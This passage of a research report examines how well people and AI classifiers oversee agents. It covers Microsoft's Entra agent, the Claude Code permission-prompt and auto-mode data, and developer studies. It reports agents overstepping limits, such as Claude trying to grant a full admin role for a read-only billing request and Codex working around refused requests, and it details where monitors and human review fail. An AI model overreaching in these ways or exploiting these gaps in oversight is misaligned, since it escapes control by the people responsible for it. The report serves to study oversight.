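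time = *α* + *β* × score,

and used it to predict the time for a score of 2.66. The published figures imply a prediction of about 71 minutes, and 40.4 is 43% less than that.

Some adjustment makes sense, because a participant who gives up on a hard question looks fast. But the line comes from comparing different people, and those with higher scores generally took longer. That doesn't mean nine more minutes would have raised the average participant's score from 1.80 to 2.66, because someone who doesn't know how to recognise a missing policy might not find it in an hour.

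Microsoft later advertised that administrators with the agent were "43% faster and with 48% more accuracy". The 43% had been adjusted upward to reflect their higher accuracy, which the advertisement didn't mention, so the claim partly counts the same benefit twice. Without the adjustment, they finished 35% sooner.

### Whether administrators accepted the suggestions

All participants had read-only access to Entra and entered their answers in a survey, so they could not lock out a colleague or expose a company's data, and they would not have to deal with the policy later. The trial is therefore good evidence that suggestions help administrators find answers, but weaker evidence of what they would approve at work.

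Bono and colleagues don't report how often participants followed the agent, or how the agent would have scored alone. The task of adding users allows a rough estimate because participants got it either right or wrong. The share who got it wrong was 51% without the agent and 24% with it. If the agent's suggestion was correct and misled nobody, it helped about 53% of the people who would otherwise have failed (27 of 51 percentage points). The rest failed despite good advice, perhaps because they rejected the suggestion, misread it or never opened it. If the suggestion was flawed, the same scores could mean that most administrators copied it.

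The researchers acknowledge that they didn't measure overreliance on the agent. All three work for Microsoft, which sells the agent. The company knew how to test for overreliance, because Bono planted wrong verdicts in the phishing trial, published the same month.

The merging task was a good opportunity to do the same. Most of the agent's suggestions tighten security, but a faulty merger can loosen it. Suppose one policy requires a second login step for the finance and legal departments, and another requires it for finance and sales. If the merged policy covers only finance and sales, legal no longer needs the second step. Participants had to write out the contents of their merged policy, but their score depended only on which two policies they chose, so an answer that left out a whole department could have earned full marks. Scoring was also lenient in the task of adding users, where participants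 needed to identify only half of the right users for a full point.

The 2024 trial offers mixed evidence on whether administrators would notice such a mistake. In it, 181 freelancers, many with little experience, summarised how a device policy would affect users. Those with the AI assistant included 69% of the key facts on average, compared with 18% for those without it. But on four multiple-choice questions about how particular settings affect users and security, those with the assistant answered 50% correctly on average and those without it 45%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

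### Safeguards against a bad acceptance

The product has safeguards in case an administrator misses a mistake at first. An organisation can require approval before the agent creates any policy. By default, the agent creates new policies itself, but in report-only mode, which logs what they would have done without enforcing them.

According to Microsoft, the log records whether the person at each sign-in would have met a policy's requirements, failed them or needed to do something more, such as complete a second login step. It also records when the policy would not have applied. An administrator can therefore find out that a policy would lock out the sales team before enforcing it. Even in report-only mode, a policy that checks devices can repeatedly prompt people on Macs and phones to select a certificate. A policy in this mode also provides no protection, because it isn't enforced.

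Once the administrator is satisfied, the policy can take effect in stages. Microsoft's *Conditional Access Optimization Agent phased rollout* describes a five-phase plan for policies that cover all users. The agent proposes which groups to include in each phase, starting with small groups that the policy is unlikely to disrupt. The administrator can edit the plan and must click to start each new phase. If the policy blocks more than 10% of sign-ins during a phase, the rollout stops and the policy returns to report-only mode.

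The 10% limit catches policies that are too strict, but one that is too lenient could pass through all five phases because it blocks almost nobody. As with the unneeded Owner role, the lack of complaints would make the policy look successful.

Report-only mode and phased rollout also don't automatically apply when an administrator accepts a change to an existing policy, and such changes are more likely than new policies to loosen security. For example, Microsoft describes the agent advising administrators to exempt an emergency account, which an organisation keeps in case a faulty policy locks everyone else out. This advice is usually sound, but exempting the wrong account could give an attacker an easier way in.

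Microsoft recommends testing changes on a report-only copy of the policy while the original remains in force. The administrator could then see in the log that the copy didn't apply to the exempted account, and compare the copy with the original. But this takes extra work, while Microsoft promotes the agent's "one-click remediations".

The agent explains a suggestion before an administrator accepts it, with a plain-language summary and a diagram of how it reached its conclusion. An administrator who isn't ready to decide can hide the suggestion for 14 days. These features make checking easier, but it is unknown whether they help administrators catch a larger share of bad suggestions.

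Organisations can also send each suggestion through ServiceNow, a system for tracking and approving changes. The agent opens a request that lists the type of policy, the people affected and the reasons, and can make the change automatically once somebody approves it. This could provide a second opinion, much like the peer review that Amazon introduced for production access. However, the agent writes the request, so a reviewer who reads nothing else is relying entirely on the agent's account.

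Microsoft's newer Identity Risk Reduction Agent, announced in preview (Microsoft, 2026), limits the possible damage more directly. It recommends protections for people whom attackers have targeted. After an administrator approves, the system creates new policies in report-only mode and doesn't change existing ones. Conditional access policies mostly add requirements, so an agent that can't edit existing ones has little scope to loosen access. Its mistakes are more likely to lock people out or leave gaps in protection.

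### Acceptance outside the trial

Microsoft doesn't appear to have published an approval rate for the Conditional Access agent's suggestions, or any later trial that included deliberately faulty suggestions. The closest figures come from an October 2025 announcement, in which Microsoft said the agent found an average of 26 policy gaps per customer per month and that 73% of customers using it had made "meaningful improvements" to their security.

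The second figure is a percentage of customers, so it doesn't show what percentage of suggestions were approved. Suppose every customer received 26 suggestions, and applying one counted as a meaningful improvement. The approval rate would be about 3% if each of the 73% applied only one, and 73% if they applied all 26. Neither rate would show how many of the suggestions were wrong.

Data from two other Microsoft tools would be more relevant, because their advice can directly preserve or grant access. According to Microsoft's overview of Entra's agents, the Access Review Agent helps reviewers decide whether people should keep their access. It gives a recommendation and a justification in a chat, and the reviewer makes the final decision. If the agent mistakenly recommended keeping someone's access, the reviewer would only have to agree for an unneeded standing permission to remain in place.

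The other tool applies to cases like the billing example. In November 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced a preview of AI recommendations for people who need a privileged role temporarily. The system suggests the least-privileged role for the task, so a good recommendation for a finance clerk would be a narrower role than Owner. Microsoft's logs could show how often people choose the suggested role or a broader one, but the announcement gives no figures.

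## Permission prompts in Claude Code: usage data and a test with 1,053 people

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Microsoft hasn't published an equivalent figure for how often administrators approve its agent's suggestions. Anthropic also tested whether people refuse dangerous requests by showing 1,053 paid testers one dangerous command each in the middle of a coding session. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it.

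### From prompts to an automated check

Claude Code has several permission modes. In Manual mode, long the default, it asks for permission before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. Commands that only read information, such as those that list a folder's contents, run without a prompt. A developer can still face dozens or hundreds of prompts a day.

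Users can avoid permission prompts by writing allow rules. A rule that covers every `python` command is very broad, because a Python program can do almost anything the user can. Users can also turn on bypass mode, which disables nearly all prompts and safety checks. Anthropic recommends it only for isolated environments, such as a container without internet access, where the agent can't damage the user's own computer.

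In March 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced a middle option, in which a second AI model, the classifier, makes most of these decisions. Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers in August, and current versions start in it on every plan.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how auto mode handles each action. It allows actions that can't change anything and those that match a narrow allow rule. It suspends broad rules, like the `python` rule, because they would let the riskiest commands skip the review. It also allows edits to files inside the project folder, since the developer can inspect and reverse them later. Most other actions go to the classifier, which makes a quick yes-or-no decision that leans towards blocking. If the classifier flags an action, it reviews the action again, reasoning step by step. When it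 blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the developer gets prompts again.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed the explanations so that they couldn't lead the classifier to a bad decision. It also found that the classifier was worse at catching overreach when it received both the explanations and the output of commands. A developer in Manual mode does see the agent's description of each command.

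### What the usage figures show

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure had reached 97% by August, and argues that such a high rate suggests many users are approving requests by reflex. The rate alone can't show this, because it combines good and bad requests.

The rise from 93% to 97% is equally hard to interpret. The agent may have made fewer bad requests, or users may have become less careful. The mix of users who still saw prompts also changed, because auto mode launched between the two dates.

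Users' settings are more revealing, because someone who switches prompts off has plainly stopped reviewing those actions.

| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| Active command-line users who had written an allow rule for shell commands by hand | 49.5% |
| Users who had used bypass mode or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command | 62% |
| Interactive sessions that started in bypass mode | 25% |

The 49.5% figure is from June 2026, when the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic reports that 5% of users had rules allowing any shell command, and another 43% had rules for programs such as `python` that allow nearly as much. If both figures are shares of all active users, as the wording suggests, nearly everyone who wrote a rule let the agent run almost anything.

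These users expanded the agent's permissions without any recommendation to do so. The prompts themselves may have been reason enough.

The bypass figure also helps estimate whether automatic approval makes an incident report more likely, which the 290 reports left open. If 25% of sessions use it, the relative risk is (80 / 210) ÷ (0.25 / 0.75) = 1.14, so sessions with automatic approval were only slightly more likely to produce a report. The estimate is rough because the reports cover several products and mostly earlier months, and people may still use automatic approval mainly for unimportant projects.

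Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* cites an earlier Anthropic study in which people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Growing trust is one explanation, and The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* adds two others, that experienced users set more ambitious tasks and that the product improved.

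*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. Some of them may therefore have stopped approving each step and instead watch the work, stepping in when something looks wrong. That could be a reasonable way to supervise file edits, but it works poorly for commands that grant access, because the access may already exist by the time the developer reacts.

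### Why users reject plans but not prompts

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts.

In plan mode, the agent reads files and explores, then proposes a plan for the whole piece of work before starting it. Developers usually have an opinion on how to build a feature, so they can judge the plan against it. A permission prompt for one command gives them less to disagree with and interrupts work they have already agreed to.

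Rejecting a plan is also easy. The option is "No, keep planning", which lets the developer tell the agent what to change, so some of the 39% are probably requests for a revision. Developers who choose plan mode have also asked to review something, unlike many who see a permission prompt.

The higher rejection rate for plans shows only that the same users who approve nearly every prompt are willing to refuse in other circumstances. It doesn't show that they catch excessive permissions in plans. A developer might reject a plan because it uses the wrong software library, then approve another that includes "give the finance team access to billing" but doesn't name a role.

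Approving a plan can also expand permissions. One option on the approval screen is "Yes, and use auto mode", which accepts the plan and lets the agent carry it out without routine prompts. If the developer started the session with bypass mode enabled, that option switches to bypass mode instead. A developer who is thinking about the plan's content may pay little attention to the permission change.

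### The experiment

Anthropic hired the 1,053 testers through a research company. The testers knew that they were taking part in a coding study and being evaluated, but not which behaviour the researchers were measuring. They worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

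Anthropic then compared the testers' decisions with the classifier's on the same commands. It published both totals and the number of commands that only one side caught. Subtraction gives the remaining cells.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier's catch rate was 89%, more than six times the testers' 13.6%. The testers' sampling error is small, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 16%.

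The table also shows that testers would have added little as a second line of defence, because they missed most of the commands that the classifier missed. If either a tester or the classifier could stop a command, the two together would have caught 943, or 89.6%. Testers refused about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so the commands that got past the classifier seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

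Other groups in similar experiments did much better. Security analysts caught 54% of malicious emails that Microsoft's phishing agent had wrongly cleared, and smartphone users refused 55% of excessive permission requests. But judging emails or permissions was their whole task, while Anthropic's testers were trying to code and the prompt interrupted them. As in Skitka's flight simulator, the information they needed was in front of them, but many probably didn't take it in.

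The result also changes how to interpret the 97% approval rate. If 1% of real prompts were dangerous and users caught 13.6% of those, refusals of dangerous requests would make up 0.14% of all prompts. Since users refuse 3% of all prompts, about 95% of their refusals would be of requests that weren't dangerous. They might refuse those because the agent was taking the wrong approach or because they had a different idea.

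### The decline over a session

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's catch rate stayed the same regardless of session length.

Habituation is the obvious explanation. Someone who has approved 50 harmless commands has learned that reading them is a waste of time. This result fits the warning from Salerno and colleagues that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference.

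Part of the decline could come from differences between testers. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random. If it didn't, the testers who had already seen 50 prompts may have been those who worked fastest and read least, and they might have approved the command at any point. Choosing the position at random would rule this out.

Even if habituation within the session caused the whole decline, it accounts for a minority of the failures. Testers early in a session still approved about 83% of the dangerous commands, so shorter sessions or fewer prompts might raise the catch rate from 5% to about 17%. Something else must explain the low catch rate early on. Testers may have brought a habit of approving prompts from other software, failed to understand the commands, or assumed that nothing in a test environment could do harm.

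### Reasons for caution

Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits if customers accept auto mode. In *Running auto mode in production*, an article on the company's site, Vorwerck (2026) reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the earlier default. Anthropic designed the experiment, published the results on the day it announced the new default, and did not publish a list of the commands or say how many different ones it used.

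This matters more for the classifier's 89% than for the testers' 13.6%. If Anthropic chose the kinds of commands that the classifier's instructions tell it to block, the classifier had an easy test. That choice wouldn't have made the commands harder for people to recognise, and if they were clearly dangerous, as Anthropic says, the testers should have found them easy to recognise too.

The setting is a better reason to doubt the testers' figure. A developer has a strong reason to stop a command that would wipe out a month of their own work, while the testers had nothing to lose. The testers may not all have been experienced developers either, since Anthropic's article calls them "professional testers" in the text and "paid developers" in a chart caption. But they knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. Developers working on their own code might well catch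 two or three times as many dangerous commands, but even three times the testers' 13.6% would be only about 41%.

The experiment's results also include only catch rates, and the classifier's 89% means little without its false-refusal rate. Anthropic measured that separately in March, when the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by agents working for its own employees. The quick first stage alone would have blocked 8.5%, so the second stage removes most of the false alarms. But in a set of 52 real actions that went beyond what an employee had asked for, the second stage also raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%.

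With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The 52 actions also can't show whether the classifier is better than people, because Anthropic found some of them through employees' refusals, which means a person had already caught the problem.

Anthropic examined the misses and found that the classifier had usually identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated the user's request as consent to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) hasn't agreed to a forced push, which can overwrite the project's shared history. Requests about access are often just as vague, and "sort out her access to billing" could seem to authorise almost any role.

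Customers' experience doesn't show how accurate the classifier is. At Gusto, a payroll software company, roughly 10% of sessions included a block, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the classifier is useful. But if sessions averaged 26 actions and the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of them, about 10% of sessions would include a block even if the agent never tried anything dangerous.

The main limitation for advice about permissions is that Anthropic didn't report separate results for commands that grant access. The 13.6% covers dangerous commands in general, and excessive access is often harder to recognise. Most developers know that a command to delete a home folder is bad, but assigning a role is a normal part of setting up a cloud service and is excessive only if a narrower role would do. People might therefore catch even fewer excessive grants, although a role with "administrator"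 in its name might make some of them stop.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review and whose account holders had agreed to this use of their data. An AI model rated each session from 0 to 10 on how severe any harm was and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 corresponds to deleting rows from a production database.

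Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained harm of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested.

This comparison is more realistic than the experiment, but it is weaker evidence that auto mode prevents harm. Users chose their own mode, and many probably chose manual approval for their riskiest work, as Anthropic advises. Someone editing a live database can cause harm of severity 7, which is rarely possible when building a prototype. The manual sessions could therefore contain more serious harm even if people reviewed commands as well as the classifier did.

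The safety systems may also flag manual and auto mode sessions at different rates. Suppose there are equally many sessions of each kind, and the systems flag 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions. If 63 flagged sessions of each kind contain serious harm, the rates of serious harm among flagged sessions are 6.3% and 2.4%, even though auto mode prevented nothing. Anthropic doesn't report what share of each kind its systems flagged, so the size of this effect is unknown.

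### A billing request that led to an administrator role

Anthropic describes a case from its own offices that closely resembles the billing example. Someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, but Claude tried to grant a cloud role with full administrative control of the account. The classifier blocked the command because the role didn't match the request.

The command would have changed real access, and it would have granted about as much excess access as possible. In Manual mode, the person who made the request would have seen the command in a prompt and could have approved it, probably without anyone noticing the excess. But Anthropic selected this single case, and no person reviewed the same command, so it doesn't show that an engineer would have missed the mistake.

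The classifier has an advantage with such requests because it compares each action with what the user asked for. By default, it also blocks granting permissions in a cloud account. Users can lift many of these blocks, but only if they name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the project branch a forced push would overwrite or, presumably, the role being granted.

This protects against an agent that chooses too broad a role, but much less against bad advice that the user has already accepted. If a chatbot recommends the Owner role and the administrator tells Claude Code to assign it to a named colleague, the classifier would probably allow the command, because the administrator has explicitly authorised a broader role than necessary. The Meta employee who made the harmful change also intended to make that change.

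### Independent tests

Outside researchers got less favourable results when they tested the classifier. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks that left the target, scope or risk deliberately unclear. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went too far. One reason is that 37% of the actions that changed something were edits to files in the project folder, which the classifier doesn't review. Among the actions it did review, it still missed 70% of those that went too far and wrongly blocked 32% of the acceptable ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their 81% and Anthropic's 17% to the different kind of work tested. Anthropic has strengthened the classifier since they ran the test in April.

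*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports results by type of harm, including two types that involve access. The table compares auto mode with an agent that needed no approval.

| Type of harm | Tasks ending in harm, no approval | Tasks ending in harm, auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Gaining higher privileges | 14.3% | 8.6% |
| Unauthorised access | 21.6% | 9.5% |
| All eight types | 19.7% | 14.8% |

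Auto mode seems to have helped with access more than with most other harms, but each of these two types had only 70 to 80 tasks, so the difference for higher privileges is about four tasks. The researchers used a Chinese model, GLM-5.3-Flash, as the agent and an OpenAI model as the classifier, so they tested auto mode's design rather than the product that Anthropic's customers use.

In a second set of tasks, the harm was hidden inside a script or program that the user had asked the agent to run. Each harmful task was paired with a safe one that had the same request and command. Auto mode blocked the command in 3.9% of the harmful tasks and 3.9% of the safe ones, so it didn't distinguish between them. A person who read only the command in a permission prompt couldn't tell them apart either.

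Wu and colleagues built a system that first runs each command in a sealed copy of the workspace, then gives an AI reviewer a short report of its effects, such as which files it changed. The system blocked 84% of the harmful commands and 1% of the safe ones. A similar report might also help people, but the researchers didn't test that.

Nobody appears to have repeated the human half of Anthropic's experiment. The closest parallel is a study by Yan, which Salerno and colleagues summarise, in which 113 people supervised a simulated agent and explicitly approved most of its overreach. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026), an independent developer, accepts that people can't be expected to review constant prompts safely, but notes that the classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. Willison also asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety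 claims, mainly those about attackers who plant instructions for an agent to find.

### When people should still review

Despite the experiment, Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. In March it wrote that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action.

This advice is compatible with the 13.6% if careful reviewers do much better than the testers, which is plausible but wasn't measured in the experiment. An engineer who switches to manual approval for a single change to a live service knows why the prompts matter and may see only a handful of them. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, for example, normally uses auto mode but checks each command by hand when a session affects production systems, weighing the time saved against how catastrophic a mistake could be.

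This depends on the engineer recognising in advance that a session is risky. The person who asked for read-only billing access had little reason to expect a command that granted control of the whole account.

Claude Code's ask rules can combine the two kinds of review because they force a prompt even in auto mode. A company could write an ask rule for commands that assign cloud roles and leave most other decisions to the classifier. Developers would then see few prompts, and each would concern access. However, the rules match the text of a command, so if the agent assigned the role from inside a script, no prompt would appear and the decision would be left to the classifier.

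## How developers and code reviewers decide what to approve

Anthropic can count how many permission prompts Claude Code users approve, but its logs don't record how closely users read each prompt. Researchers asked 203 developers about this in August and September 2026 for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review.

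### Careful with code, less careful with actions

The survey listed seven types of action. The share of developers who said they often approved a type without close review ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet, external services or connected tools. The overall figure is higher because it includes anyone who reported this for at least one type. Approving a familiar or harmless action without close review can be reasonable, so the researchers treat it as a habit rather than a mistake.

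The same developers seem to have the habit for several types of action. If the habits were independent, more than 80% of developers would have had at least one, since even seven types at 21% each would give 1 − 0.79⁷ = 81%. A related result suggests that the developer matters more than the activity. Differences between developers explained 28% of the variation in how much independence they gave their agents, while differences between activities, such as testing and planning, explained 2%.

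Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers. With about 100 people in each group, a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

Reviewing finished code and answering a permission prompt require different skills. A developer can view finished code as a diff, which shows the lines that changed, then reread it and run it. To answer a permission prompt, the developer has to predict an action's effects, usually from the command alone, as Zhong and colleagues noted. Those effects may never appear in the code. For example, an agent that assigned somebody the Owner role while working could produce exactly the same program as one that didn't.

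Developers who inspected diffs reported closer review of four of the seven types of action, including destructive or privileged commands and changes to production settings. Privileged commands run with administrator rights, so they are among the types closest to permission-expanding advice. The researchers suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check before they approve, but people who read diffs may also be more careful in general. The researchers tested 76 combinations of review practice and action type and found only six significant links. One was odd, in that developers who consulted documentation were more likely to approve the reading of secrets without close review.

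### Why knowing about incidents went with less care

Most of the developers knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents. Of those who did, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported no incident or concern.

This association doesn't show that hearing about incidents makes people careless. Someone who works with agents all day sees more prompts and hears more stories about what can go wrong. After the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, the odds of approving without close review were still 2.8 times as high among those who knew of an incident. But the researchers had no data on workload or the number of prompts each person saw. The influence could also run the other way, because a developer who approves requests without reading them is more likely to have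 an incident to report. Some respondents may also agree with more survey items than others.

The result is evidence that publicity about incidents isn't enough. The training that helped Skitka's students covered how to avoid errors, which a news story about a deleted database usually doesn't.

The 65 developers who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported more approval without close review than other respondents for six of the seven action types. Developers who gave their agents more independence also tended to review requests less closely, and were no more likely to use other safeguards to compensate. Only 20% of all respondents logged or audited their agents' actions, so most would have no such record to check for excessive permissions later.

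### What developers say they consider

To study the reasons behind such decisions, Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. The interviewees talked about the scope and risk of an action, whether it fitted the task, the environment the agent was working in, their familiarity with the agent, and time pressure. The table includes the survey's main figures.

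| Response | Type of request or condition | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| More likely to grant | Read-only access | 98% |
| | Controlled or isolated environment | 82% |
| | Clearly limited scope | 81% |
| | Trusted tool or vendor | 57% |
| Less likely to grant | Deleting files | 69% |
| | Action that doesn't fit the task | 67% |
| Would never grant | Access to sensitive data | 62% |
| | Access to email or other personal information | 59% |
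| | Root or sudo access | 56% |
| | Deletion | 23% |

Root is the account with full control of a Linux or Mac computer, and `sudo` is a command that lets a user run other commands with root's permissions. More than half of the respondents ruled out root or `sudo` access completely. Fewer ruled out deletion completely, perhaps because developers often have backups. One interviewee who was wary of deletion requests relied on backups and Git to make mistakes recoverable.

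Some 77% of respondents said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. But 34% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee, describing a three-hour deadline, said "I'm not going to read anything" and planned to test the result afterwards and ship it if it worked.

These rules of thumb are sensible, but most of them wouldn't flag the Owner role in the billing example. Assigning a role fits the task, isn't unexpected and deletes nothing, and the command may not contain the word `sudo`. Only the question of scope would reveal the problem, and the administrator can't answer it without knowing what an Owner can do. People who rely on these rules are likely to be better at noticing an action that doesn't fit the task than one that fits but grants too much access.

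Some of the 290 reports showed that a refusal doesn't always stop an agent. One interviewee turned down several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new method stayed within the limits. Salerno and colleagues propose letting users specify whether they are refusing one action or ruling out a whole approach. Otherwise, an agent denied access to a password file might look for the password elsewhere.

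### Reviewers who approve more as they go

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) used records of what reviewers did instead of surveys, which depend on people noticing their own habits. The data covered 11,429 reviews over about seven months in 2025 by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents on GitHub. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half.

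Many reviews only leave comments, so the low approval rates don't mean that reviewers rejected most of the code. Between the first tenth of each person's reviews and the last tenth, approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4% and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Among reviews that either approved the code or requested changes, the share of approvals rose from 71% to 88%.

Yu and colleagues think it more likely that reviewers approved more of the agents' pull requests because they had become habituated and stopped looking closely than because the agents had earned their trust. If the agents had earned trust, they argue, reviewers would have approved more but inspected the code just as thoroughly. Instead, the number of comments attached to particular lines of code fell by 22%, and it tended to fall most among reviewers whose approval rates had risen most. Approval of human-written code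 in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. The agents' later pull requests were also no smaller than their earlier ones.

A drop in comments is limited evidence that reviewers are checking less carefully, because a comment usually records a fault or a question. Better code would draw fewer comments and more approvals even from a reviewer who read every line. It can also be rational to inspect a reliable source less. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of the code's quality. They found that approval was associated with the number of reviews a person had done, not the date, which is some evidence against a general improvement in the agents. But reviewers who also assign the agent's work may learn to give it better instructions, and so receive better code as they gain experience.

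The study is good evidence that approval rises with experience, but much weaker evidence of why. Planting faults in some of the pull requests, as Anthropic planted dangerous commands, would show whether the share of faults caught falls with experience.

Merging code differs from granting access because a reviewer can examine the finished work, run tests on it, and usually reverse the merge. Faulty code is also more likely than an excessive grant to cause visible problems. The two decisions overlap in companies that define their cloud roles in code, where one line in a pull request can give someone the Owner role.

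### Confident and wrong

In a laboratory study, *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The researchers planted faults in two of the tasks, so that the agent's code was wrong but passed the automatic checks. They warned participants that these checks covered only basic functions. In one of the two tasks, the program had to add up a member's charges, but the agent's version ignored refunds. Participants could have exposed the fault by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should have left a balance of zero.

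Participants found and fixed the hidden fault in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were only slightly more confident when they succeeded.

| Where the attempt failed | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
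| Tested for a specific problem, but not the real one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the fault but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the fault but didn't fix it | 4 |

Most of those who failed had therefore done some checking of their own. They had mostly confirmed that the code worked and hadn't looked for ways it could break. An administrator makes the same kind of check when they assign a colleague the Owner role and then ask whether the colleague can see the bill. The useful test would be to ask what else the colleague can now do.

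Programming skill seemed to help. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden faults and the six beginners fixed 17%, though these groups are small. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

Participants also seemed to become more alert after an obvious failure, but not for long. When a task with a hidden fault came straight after one in which the agent's code had visibly failed, they fixed 12 of 24 faults. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. The second group had just six people, and some faults were much harder than others, so this is only suggestive. If it holds more widely, reviewers who become cautious after an incident may relax once the agent next succeeds.

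A larger experiment also found overconfidence. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, asked 86 Python programmers to judge statements that an AI model had written about how code behaves. The programmers correctly judged 74% of the correct statements and 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. In the terms used for permission requests, they had a catch rate of 49% and a false-refusal rate of 26%. Plain-language explanations did not help overall.

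Showing people more of what an agent did may not solve the problem. For *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The participants checked the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and records its steps with screenshots.

In the first study, one task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three of the six participants noticed. In another task, a participant believed a record that listed three items in a shopping cart when the cart held two.

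The second study tested different summaries of the record. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, although the tasks also differed between summaries. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

For the third study, the researchers built a new display around that list and linked each item to the relevant part of the record. Participants who correctly identified a wrong answer took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the ordinary record. But overall accuracy barely changed, at 77.1% with the new display and 72.9% without it. When participants mistook a wrong answer for a right one, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 without it. A clearer permission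 prompt could likewise make operators faster and more confident without making them better at refusing bad requests, so a company that tests one should measure how many bad requests operators catch, as well as their satisfaction or speed.

### What people say and what they do

The self-reports aren't always consistent. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 70% of respondents said they paid close attention to permissions. But when asked how they handled requests, only 48% said they read them carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved them by default. Some of the 70% may count skimming as close attention, or may have been thinking only of risky requests.

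Experienced developers also say they are firmly in charge of their agents. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) combined 13 field observations with a survey of 99 developers, and concluded that experienced developers control agents through planning and active supervision. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) found less consistent supervision in interviews with 17 developers, who put real effort into instructions and plans but rarely watched an agent at work. Twelve of the 17 worked for the same company as the researchers, and most gave their agents small tasks, which reduced the need to watch.

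These developers used shortcuts to save time when reviewing the results. They assumed the agent had followed its plan, treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and skimmed summaries for anything odd. They also tended to trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects. One said of a library they had never used, "I usually will have to trust the model." This last shortcut is the most dangerous for permissions, because an administrator who doesn't know Azure's roles would defer to the chatbot when its advice most needed checking.

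Logs of real work show that developers often object to an agent's work, mostly by correcting it or reporting a failure. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who agreed to share them. Users objected in roughly half of turns and interrupted the agent in 4.5%. The logs don't cover permission decisions separately. But in the survey of 203 developers, 65% said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way, and 34% because it was about to run a risky command. Claude Code users likewise reject plans far more often than permission prompts.

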